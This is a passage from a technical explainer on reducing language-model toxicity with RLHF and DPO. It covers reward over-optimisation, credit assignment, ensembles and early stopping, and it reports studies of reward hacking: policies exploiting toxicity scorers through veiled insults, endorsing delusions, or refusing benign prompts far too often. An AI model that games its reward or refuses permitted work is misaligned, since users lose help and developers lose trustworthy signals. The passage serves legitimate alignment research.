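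The formula also shows exactly how β affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model continues some opening with an insult 60% of the time and politely 40% of the time, and that the insult gets a reward of 0 and the polite continuation a reward of 1. The optimal policy multiplies the polite continuation's probability by exp(1/β), leaves the insult's unchanged, and then divides both by Z. The polite continuation's share rises to 42% with β = 10, 64% with β = 1, and 99.99% with β = 0.1.

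However small β is, even perfect training makes the insult rare but not impossible. Responses with equal scores also keep their relative odds, so a sneer that scores as well as a courteous reply becomes more likely by the same factor. Actual training only approximates π\*, because it samples a tiny part of the possible text and usually stops well before the objective reaches its maximum.

### DPO, which learns from pairs directly

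The optimal-policy formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So anyone who had the optimal policy could read the reward off its probabilities, except for Z(x), which nobody can compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula for human choices uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts the policy under training in place of π\* and obtains a loss for the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r:

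−log σ(β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)]).

This is the reward model's loss from before, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. The reward is implicit because no separate network computes it. It depends only on how much more or less likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method makes training much simpler and more stable because developers no longer need a reward-modelling stage or a reinforcement learning algorithm.

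In the example of the two messages about the late report, the policy initially matches the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the probability of the annotator's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the polite draft and halves that of the insulting one, the difference after scaling by β = 0.1 is only 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The reward model in the earlier example reached a probability of 0.88 with a gap of 2 between the scores. DPO would reach the same probability only if the odds of the polite draft against the insulting one rose by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. As in PPO, a small β permits large departures from the reference model.

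The loss depends only on the gap between the two drafts, so it can fall while the polite draft becomes less likely, as long as the insulting draft's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to text that appears in neither draft. Basic DPO also trains on pairs collected beforehand, so if the policy develops a new way of being rude during training, nothing scores it. PPO would penalise the new behaviour if the reward model recognised it. But DPO has no fixed scorer whose flaws the policy could learn to exploit. The 2023 paper left open whether the policy can still be trained too hard on the preferences, and how that would show.

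### How far toxicity fell

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is a widely copied recipe. Its reward comes from a classifier that labels text as hateful or neutral. The reward is the classifier's raw output for "neutral", before conversion into a probability, because this made training smoother. The recipe uses only RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, since a model that rarely writes anything toxic has little to learn from. The main experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to today's models.

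Hugging Face tested three models on 400 toxic comments from a different dataset. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.115 for GPT-Neo 125M, from 0.188 to 0.092 for GPT-Neo 2.7B, and from 0.170 to 0.151 for GPT-J-6B, the largest. With only 400 texts and scores this scattered, the difference for GPT-J could easily be chance. Hugging Face found the larger models hard to train because they collapsed when the learning rate was too high, and it had frozen some of GPT-J's layers to fit the training on one graphics card. By default, the toxicity metric uses the same classifier that supplied the reward. The test can therefore show that the policy learned to get better scores from that classifier, but not whether readers would notice an improvement.

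Lu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They trained on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective API as the reward, and tested on 10,000 harmless ones. Besides PPO, they tried their own method, Quark, which sorts the model's outputs into five groups by score and puts a token for the group in front of each output. Quark then trains the model to predict the text as in ordinary language modeling, with a KL penalty. After training, they put the token for the best group in front of every prompt.

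Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, later ran DPO on the same model as a baseline for a rival method of their own. The results, on the two standard measures, were:

| Method | Tested by | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Lu and colleagues | 0.527 → 0.218 | 0.520 → 0.044 |
| Quark | Lu and colleagues | 0.527 → 0.196 | 0.520 → 0.035 |
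| DPO | Weng and colleagues | 0.385 → 0.180 | 0.254 → 0.026 |

PPO, Quark and DPO each cut the toxicity probability by between 90% and 93% from the untrained model's score in the same paper, so there is little reason to prefer one. DPO's final figures seem better than the older ones for PPO and Quark that Weng and colleagues print beside them, but the untrained model scored 0.520 in one paper and 0.254 in the other, on what should be the same test. The most likely reason is that Perspective API had changed. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, rescored every method they compared because of such changes.

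Lu and colleagues used Perspective both to reward the model and to test it, so their human ratings matter more than the automatic ones. Shown pairs of continuations, people judged Quark's less toxic than the original model's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%, and saw no difference in the rest. This improvement looks modest beside the fall in the automatic score from 0.520 to 0.035, but much of the contrast arises because that score counts the worst of 25 attempts. When raters compared Quark with PPO on these prompts, they judged each less toxic in 12% of cases, so they did not notice Quark's small lead in the automatic scores.

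Training also made the text less varied. After DPO, the share of distinct two-word sequences in GPT-2 Large's output fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and the entropy of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. Weng and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in Gemma-2B, a 2024 Google model, when DPO reduced its toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.06. Some loss of variety is inevitable when training removes a kind of text, but Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, suspect that some methods go further and limit the model to a few safe continuations. If so, part of the fall in toxicity comes from this extra loss of variety.

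Reward training may not be necessary for gains of this kind. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) trained two copies of each of two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on written dialogues in which someone answers a hateful message with a reasoned objection. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, using as the reward the same hate-speech classifier that Hugging Face had used. Perspective scored the models' replies to 5,549 toxic prompts. For RedPajama, the share of toxic replies fell from 13% to 9% with fine-tuning and to 10% with reinforcement learning. For Falcon, it fell from 10% to 8% with either method.

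The sample replies differ more than the totals. One prompt insulted the looks and voices of Black people. The fine-tuned Falcon replied that the statement was offensive and reinforced stereotypes, and this reply scored 0.13 for toxicity. The version trained with rewards called the prompt a "remarkable piece of prose" and added that we are all brothers and sisters. Its reply scored 0.32, below the usual threshold of 0.5, and Scalena and colleagues list it among the successes. One example can't show how common such replies were, but the difference is to be expected, because the written dialogues contained examples of good answers, while the classifier could only indicate that an answer wasn't hateful.

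### Which words earned the score

Suppose the policy writes "Thanks for sending the figures so quickly, you useless idiot" and receives a low score. Working out which words lowered the score is called the credit assignment problem. In a scheme like that of Faal and colleagues, every token gets the same negative advantage, so training makes "thanks" less likely along with "idiot". Over many samples the errors tend to cancel, because "thanks" also appears in plenty of text that scores well and "idiot" rarely does. This takes a lot of samples, and longer responses need more. A value model helps by estimating where in the text the expected score fell, though it has to learn this from the same whole-text scores.

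Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, scored the text after every sentence instead. If T(y₁…y_j) is Perspective's toxicity score for the first j sentences, the reward for sentence j is

T(y₁…y_{j−1}) − T(y₁…y_j).

A sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward. If the toxicity score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third, the second sentence gets −0.6 and the third gets +0.1. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total reward is the starting score minus the final one. Apart from a constant, this is the same as a single reward for the whole text, so the policy can't gain by writing an insult and then softening it. Scoring each sentence only changes how the reward is divided among the sentences.

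Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with PPO, once with a single reward for the whole text and once with a reward for each sentence. For each prompt, they took the highest toxicity score among four outputs of up to 48 tokens. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps and did less damage to fluency, which researchers usually estimate with perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a larger model. Perplexity was 9.6 before training, 11.8 with the single reward and 9.8 with the sentence rewards. However, sentence rewards require running the scorer several times per text. Perspective again provided both the rewards and the test scores, which casts more doubt on the overall fall in toxicity than on the advantage of the sentence rewards, since both versions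 were trained and tested with the same scorer.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward for every token isn't necessarily better than a coarser one. People judge whole responses, often inconsistently, and dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens can magnify the noise. The method rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how much the reward model's score changes, and uses the changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits.

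Chen and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A version that only reweighted tokens was the least stable at higher learning rates and drifted furthest from the reference model late in training, with a KL divergence of 0.0090 against 0.0052 for ordinary RLHF. Their evidence that the full method steadies training is stronger than their evidence that it makes text less toxic. The gains on toxicity were small. On RealToxicityPrompts, a separate reward model rated the full method's outputs above those of ordinary RLHF in 48.4% of comparisons and below them in 45.4%, and the full method lost narrowly to an older one that assigns credit to individual tokens.

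The problem grows when training combines several rewards, such as those for accuracy, format and tone. If every token receives their sum, a contemptuous phrase in a correct answer gets credit for the correctness. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) directs each reward to the tokens that affect it. With three rewards, the gain was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points on writing database queries, and with five to thirteen rewards, it was 2.4 to 3.2 points on following detailed instructions. Neither task involves toxicity, but the method may well be useful for chat assistants, whose tone is usually one requirement among many.

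An annotator who rejects a reply in a preference pair doesn't mark which words were toxic. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore applies its training token by token. The method acts on the model's internal features, whereas DPO acts on the probabilities of its outputs. The paper's experiments indicate that token-level training keeps the changes confined to toxic text.

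## What happens when the score is pushed too far

A reward model can rank most replies correctly and still make a language model more toxic, if training follows its scores far enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt has only three possible replies. The reference model writes an open insult with probability 0.30, a veiled insult with probability 0.10 and a harmless reply with probability 0.60, so 40% of its replies are toxic. The reward model gives the open insult 0, the veiled insult 1.1 and the harmless reply 1.0. Its only mistake is to score the veiled insult slightly above the harmless reply. On pairs of different replies drawn from the reference model, its rankings would be correct 78% of the time, which is respectable for a reward model.

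The optimal policy multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β) and then divides by the total, where r is the score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is 1 for the open insult, 245 for the veiled insult and 148 for the harmless reply. The products are 0.3, 24.5 and 89.0, and dividing each by their sum gives the third row of this table:

| β | Open insult | Veiled insult | Harmless reply | Toxic in total | Average score |
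|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 73% | 27% | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 21% | 78% | 22% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 31% | 69% | 31% | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 55% | 1.06 |

As β decreases, toxicity falls at first because the open insult scores much worse than the other replies. It reaches a minimum of about 20% near β = 0.33. By then the open insult has almost gone, and the policy can improve its score much further only by replacing harmless replies with veiled insults. The odds of a veiled insult against a harmless reply are exp(0.1/β)/6, which start at 1 to 6 and pass 1 to 1 before β falls to 0.05. With a small enough β, nearly every reply is a veiled insult. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when toxicity starts rising again.

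The later stage, in which the proxy reward still rises while the true goal gets worse, is called over-optimisation. It is the most severe form of Goodhart's law, because the measure has become misleading. The numbers above are made up, so they show only that a small error in the scorer is enough to cause this. Experiments are needed to measure how soon the true goal starts to get worse with real reward models.

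### Measuring the turning point

Finding the turning point requires knowing the true quality of the outputs at many stages of training, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard for quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

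The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed two simple formulas:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, the optimised model is worse than the one the developers started with. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose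 the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

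The result on the KL penalty matters most for toxicity training, where developers commonly rely on the penalty to keep the policy sensible. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They compare its effect to ending the training early, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings. In the three-reply example, β likewise only selects a row of the table, and no value of β brings toxicity much below 20%, because the penalty does not correct the scorer.

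Random noise in the reward score can slow the improvement in quality but not reverse it. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any rise in the score from choosing high-scoring outputs is a real improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to a different problem, which they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but worse beyond a certain length. Toxicity classifiers are exposed to this problem. Wu and colleagues note that Perspective, which they used as the reward, was trained on comments from online platforms and not on outputs from the policy they were training.

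Two more varieties are possible. First, a feature can accompany quality without contributing to it. For example, polite comments often contain "with respect", so the scorer may learn to reward the phrase. Second, a capable policy might deliberately manipulate the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they advise against extending the formulas to models that are strong enough.

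The gold model is also a proxy for what people want. The experiments capture the errors that arise when a small model imitates a larger one, but not the larger model's own errors. If the gold model had given polite contempt high scores, the gold score would have risen as polite contempt became more common.

### How much training the preference data can support

Too much training also damages policies trained with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. Under the loosest limits on that movement, most runs performed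 best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

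A developer watching the usual training statistics would have missed the decline, because for DPO neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses was closely related to the quality of its outputs. Rafailov and colleagues report similar over-optimisation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which are closer to toxicity than Reddit summaries are.

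If some amount of training is too much, developers need to know how the limit depends on their data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer for a simplified setting in which the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M the number of human comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, then

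gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The part with K follows from a general inequality that bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The part with M comes from counting responses, since M comparisons involve at most 2M of them and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

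The KL divergence that developers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, because allowing less wastes information and allowing more risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and only 57% for growth in proportion to M. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the optimal policy, so the law has not yet been tested against human preferences or with a trained policy.

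None of these studies measured toxicity. They defined "true" quality as a general judgment of answers or summaries, and the constants a and b for a toxicity reward are unknown. The studies give good reason to expect a turning point in toxicity training, but they can't be used to predict where it would occur.

### What over-optimisation looks like in toxicity training

A model can easily avoid toxic language by writing nothing, repeating a harmless word, changing the subject or refusing to answer. These responses contain nothing for a toxicity classifier to penalize.

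Faal and colleagues saw repetition when they trained GPT-2 without the KL penalty. For other shortcuts, the best evidence comes from rewards with a similar structure. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write factually consistent summaries. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error. A model trained against toxicity could take the same shortcut, because a reply that hardly engages with the prompt is unlikely to offend. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, one of the paper's reward models gave a good score to an off-topic reply. Red-teaming researchers, who train one model to provoke another into hateful output, have also seen a policy exploit the hate-speech classifier that supplied its reward, and a stronger classifier reduced the problem.

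Needless refusals are better documented. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that PPO training had made over-cautious. It refused 89.8% of harmful prompts, as intended, but also 23.4% of plainly benign ones. The paper doesn't report how often the model refused benign prompts before the training, so the reward may not account for all of the 23.4%. The refusals also concern harm in general, not only toxic language. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's experience with early assistants, which could score well on harmlessness by refusing.

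The most consistent side effect is a loss of variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) had models based on LLaMA 7B write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. A model trained with RLHF wrote summaries of the same post that were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, than those from a model trained only to imitate examples. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but the change was much smaller.

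Raising the KL penalty made the summaries of a given post even less varied, although the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to a more varied model. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in early tests on following instructions, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. In the DPO experiment that trained GPT-2 Large against toxicity, variety fell moderately.

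Less variety can lower the standard toxicity figures without making the model's typical output less toxic, because those figures depend on the worst of 25 continuations. If each continuation independently has a 4.2% chance of being toxic, about two thirds of prompts produce at least one toxic continuation. If the model wrote the same continuation all 25 times, only 4.2% of prompts would produce a toxic one, although a user who asked once would face the same risk in both cases. Real training reduces variety far less than this, and lost variety probably explains only a small part of the 90% reductions in toxicity probability. The effect is still a reason to report the average toxicity of single continuations alongside the worst of 25.

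### Using several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, a reply that one model scores too highly will usually get a low score from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold reward model of seven billion parameters and ensembles of five small proxies. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average so that disagreement lowers the reward. In half of the experiments, they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people.

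In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles outperformed a single reward model by up to about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models eliminated the decline in gold score, while averaging the scores did so only on clean labels. Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The first two methods reduced it but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

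Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with reward models trained on human judgments. They pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text, and then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on the best of 16 responses. Ensembles depend on such differences, and reward models that shared their pretraining differed less.

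In best-of-n tests on summaries, the output chosen by a single reward model beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The gain is useful, but pretraining five models is expensive.

Ensembles of reward models didn't prevent hacks that worked on every member. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post, and every member of the ensemble gave them high scores.

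The two studies differ partly because of how the labels went wrong. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that all five models could learn. Human preferences do contain patterns, and models trained on the same judgments tend to extend them in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this: if the reward models' errors average out, enlarging the ensemble brings the policy closer to the one the true reward would produce, but if the models share a bias, the policy converges to the one favoured by their biased average.

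In the three-reply example, suppose one scorer gives the veiled insult 1.1 and four others give it 0.5, while all five agree on the other replies. The average is 0.62, and at β = 0.05 the toxic share is below 0.01% instead of 55%. If all five give 1.1, the average and the minimum are both 1.1, the variance is zero, and the toxic share stays at 55%. Toxicity scorers may well be closer to the second case, because classifiers trained on the same comments, with the disputed ones removed, all lack the same examples.

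Preference models are also hard to combine because their scores have no fixed zero. One model's 2 may mean the same as another's 7, so taking the lowest score makes no sense. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair near zero. Classifiers trained on a separate toxicity label for each text don't have this problem.

### Stopping in time

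The simplest fix is to stop training before quality declines. Developers can pause at intervals, have people rate new outputs, and end the training when the ratings drop. In the three-reply example, stopping at the best point would cut toxicity from 40% to 20%, and almost all the remaining toxic replies would be veiled insults.

Human ratings are slow, so developers may prefer to use another model to detect the decline. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two models: a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the training reward, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. A developer who relies on a closely related scorer to detect the decline is therefore likely to stop training too late.

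Deciding when to stop training is harder with several rewards, because each one stops being useful at a different point. Optimizing a toxicity score might still improve the text after optimizing a fluency score has begun to harm it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore set a target for each reward. They first looked for each reward's "proxy point", the value beyond which increases make the evaluation worse. Their most successful method then kept the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding the average of each reward at its proxy point. During training, the method raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its target and lowers the weight when the reward is above it, and the weight can become negative.

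One experiment trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue with two rewards, one for resembling a reference reply in wording and another for matching its intent. The average of several other automatic measures stood in for true quality. A constrained method, which set a target for each reward, did better than carefully tuned PPO and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. The targets had to be accurate, since setting them 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding both targets together also helped, because the rewards were correlated and raising one changed the other.

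Moskovitz and colleagues needed several training runs to find the targets, though a later variant searched for them within a single run. Every variant requires some access to the true evaluation. Neither of the two rewards measured toxicity.

Such a constraint on the average score adds little when there is only one reward. In the three-reply example, the policy in the row for β = 0.2 is the closest to the reference model of all policies with an average score of 1.02, so fixing the average score is just another way to choose a row. Capping each individual score would change the result. If every score above 1.0 counted as 1.0, the veiled insult and the harmless reply would tie and keep their original odds of 1 to 6. Toxicity would fall towards 14% and stay there, however small β became. But this works only if someone knows the score above which the scorer stops being reliable.

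Collecting fresh judgments during training addresses the problem more directly, because the new comparisons cover the kind of text the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra b·d·log k. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. They did not test it, and it must fail at some point, since log k grows without limit.

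### Finding what the score rewards by mistake

A developer who knows which feature is inflating the score could remove its influence and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. *InfoRM* (2024) tries to remove such features by training the reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict human preferences. This should help with features that merely happen to accompany good answers, but a feature that annotators favour, such as a confident tone, would survive because it helps to predict their choices.

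The method of Beigi and colleagues starts from a finished model and works backwards to the reward that shaped it. It relies on the same relation between policy and reward as DPO, but a separate network learns the reward:

1. For each prompt, the network sees one response from the trained policy and four from the model before RLHF. It learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered scores and the real ones was between 0.81 and 0.89.
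2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of internal numbers as a combination of a few active features, breaks each score into separate contributions.
3. The researchers supply between 100 and 500 responses that they know to be hacked, meaning high-scoring but bad. The method flags any feature that raises the reward on those responses by at least two standard deviations more than it usually does.
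4. They train the policy further, either leaving out the flagged contributions or subtracting them as a penalty.

For the over-cautious model, the method flagged 19 features, which fell into three groups: stock refusals, hedging and deference, and phrases that invoke safety. The results with the penalty were the best on both kinds of prompt:

| Treatment | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
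|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Reward clipping | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| *InfoRM* | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Penalty on hacked features | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The KL penalty made the model less cautious overall, so it also refused fewer harmful prompts. The penalty on hacked features reduced needless refusals by almost two thirds without making the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. In a separate test with a known gold reward, this penalty also shrank the gap between the proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41.

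The third step is the weak point, because someone must already have recognised the hack and collected examples of it. Needless refusals are easy to recognise, but veiled contempt is a problem because the scorer misses it and annotators often do too. Developers with a few hundred good examples of it could also add them to the reward model's training data, a simpler option that Beigi and colleagues did not compare with their method.

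Prompt optimisation could help find hacks that nobody has described yet. It improves the model's standing instructions and leaves its parameters unchanged. One language model carries out tasks, and a second reads the answers and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to earn higher rewards. The resulting strategy is written in plain language. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model earned its reward by endorsing delusions, but only when the user trusted AI uncritically.

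When the optimised instructions led to frequent hacking, the trick was usually spelled out in the instructions. Models trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The researchers then had another model delete the lines describing the trick from the instructions. This lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and made hacking rarer, without retraining.

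In most of these runs, Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimiser to look for loopholes, and they told the deleting model which trick to remove. They report that the instructions were still more revealing than the reasoning when they left out the request to look for loopholes. They also chose tricks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which favours the instructions in the comparison. None of the tasks involved toxic language, but developers could easily try the procedure on a toxicity scorer before training a policy against it. If the best-scoring instructions recommended polite contempt, developers would learn about the flaw by reading them.

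## When a falling toxicity score stops meaning less toxicity

Most reported falls in toxicity are falls in a classifier's score. That score is a useful guide while a model still writes plenty of openly abusive text. As abuse becomes rare, the classifier's mistakes make up a growing share of what it flags, and lowering the score further may no longer make the text less toxic. The clearest evidence comes from a DeepMind study in which Welbl and colleagues had people rate a model's outputs with and without several detoxification methods.

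### What people made of the detoxified text

Welbl and colleagues tried three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a large collection of web text called C4, less toxic. They trained new copies after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They also applied the output filter described earlier. The third method, PPLM, uses a small classifier to predict toxicity from the model's internal activations as it generates text. It then shifts those activations to lower the predicted toxicity, while keeping the next-token probabilities close to the original.

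The table shows the toxicity probability by Perspective's scores:

| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The researchers had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained hardly any high-scoring text, so the researchers included more of it and weighted the ratings to compensate.

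The reduction in toxicity was real, since the average human toxicity rating fell from treatment to treatment almost in step with the average Perspective score.

After the strong treatments, raters judged most continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In that range, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings on toxic prompts fell from 0.65 for the untreated model to 0.13 for the model with the strictest data filter. The evidence is most limited for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods, because its sample had only three texts in that range.

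Many of the false alarms mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. An output containing the word isn't necessarily a false alarm, since plenty of real abuse is aimed at gay people. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

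Other false alarms occur because the standard test cuts each continuation off after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, so "assistant" can become "ass". The human study avoided this by using longer continuations and dropping unfinished sentences.

### Why the last alarms are mostly false

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this result. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. A classifier flags 80 of the toxic texts and 1% of the 900 harmless ones, so 90% of the 89 flagged texts are toxic. Training then replaces 76 of the 80 flagged toxic texts with harmless ones. The classifier now flags the remaining 4 and about 10 harmless texts, so about 70% of the flagged texts are harmless. It still misses the other 20 toxic texts.

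The number of flagged texts has fallen from 89 to 14, a drop of 84%, while the number of toxic texts has fallen from 100 to 24, a drop of 76%. So far the score overstates the improvement only slightly. But if further training brings the 14 flagged texts down to zero, it will remove only 4 toxic texts along with 10 harmless ones, and 20 toxic texts will remain despite a perfect score.

Perspective scores may also overstate the probability of toxicity when toxic text is rare. Welbl and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues, reviewing research that used the tool, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. On such data, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only one text in 100 is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%.

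The DeepMind study did not test RLHF. Steering was the closest treatment, because it also pushes the text towards a better classifier score while limiting the KL divergence, but it does not change the model's parameters. The lesson still applies to RLHF, because the arithmetic depends on how rare toxicity has become and on the classifier's errors, regardless of what made toxicity fall. If the reward model has the same bias, then once the language model has stopped producing open insults, avoiding harmless sentences about gay people is one of the few ways left to raise the score.

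The 30.2% figure itself doesn't carry over to reward training. The false alarm rate might well be lower there, because a policy that has stopped mentioning gay people can't trigger false alarms about them. A low rate after reward training could therefore result from the bias.

### What minorities lose

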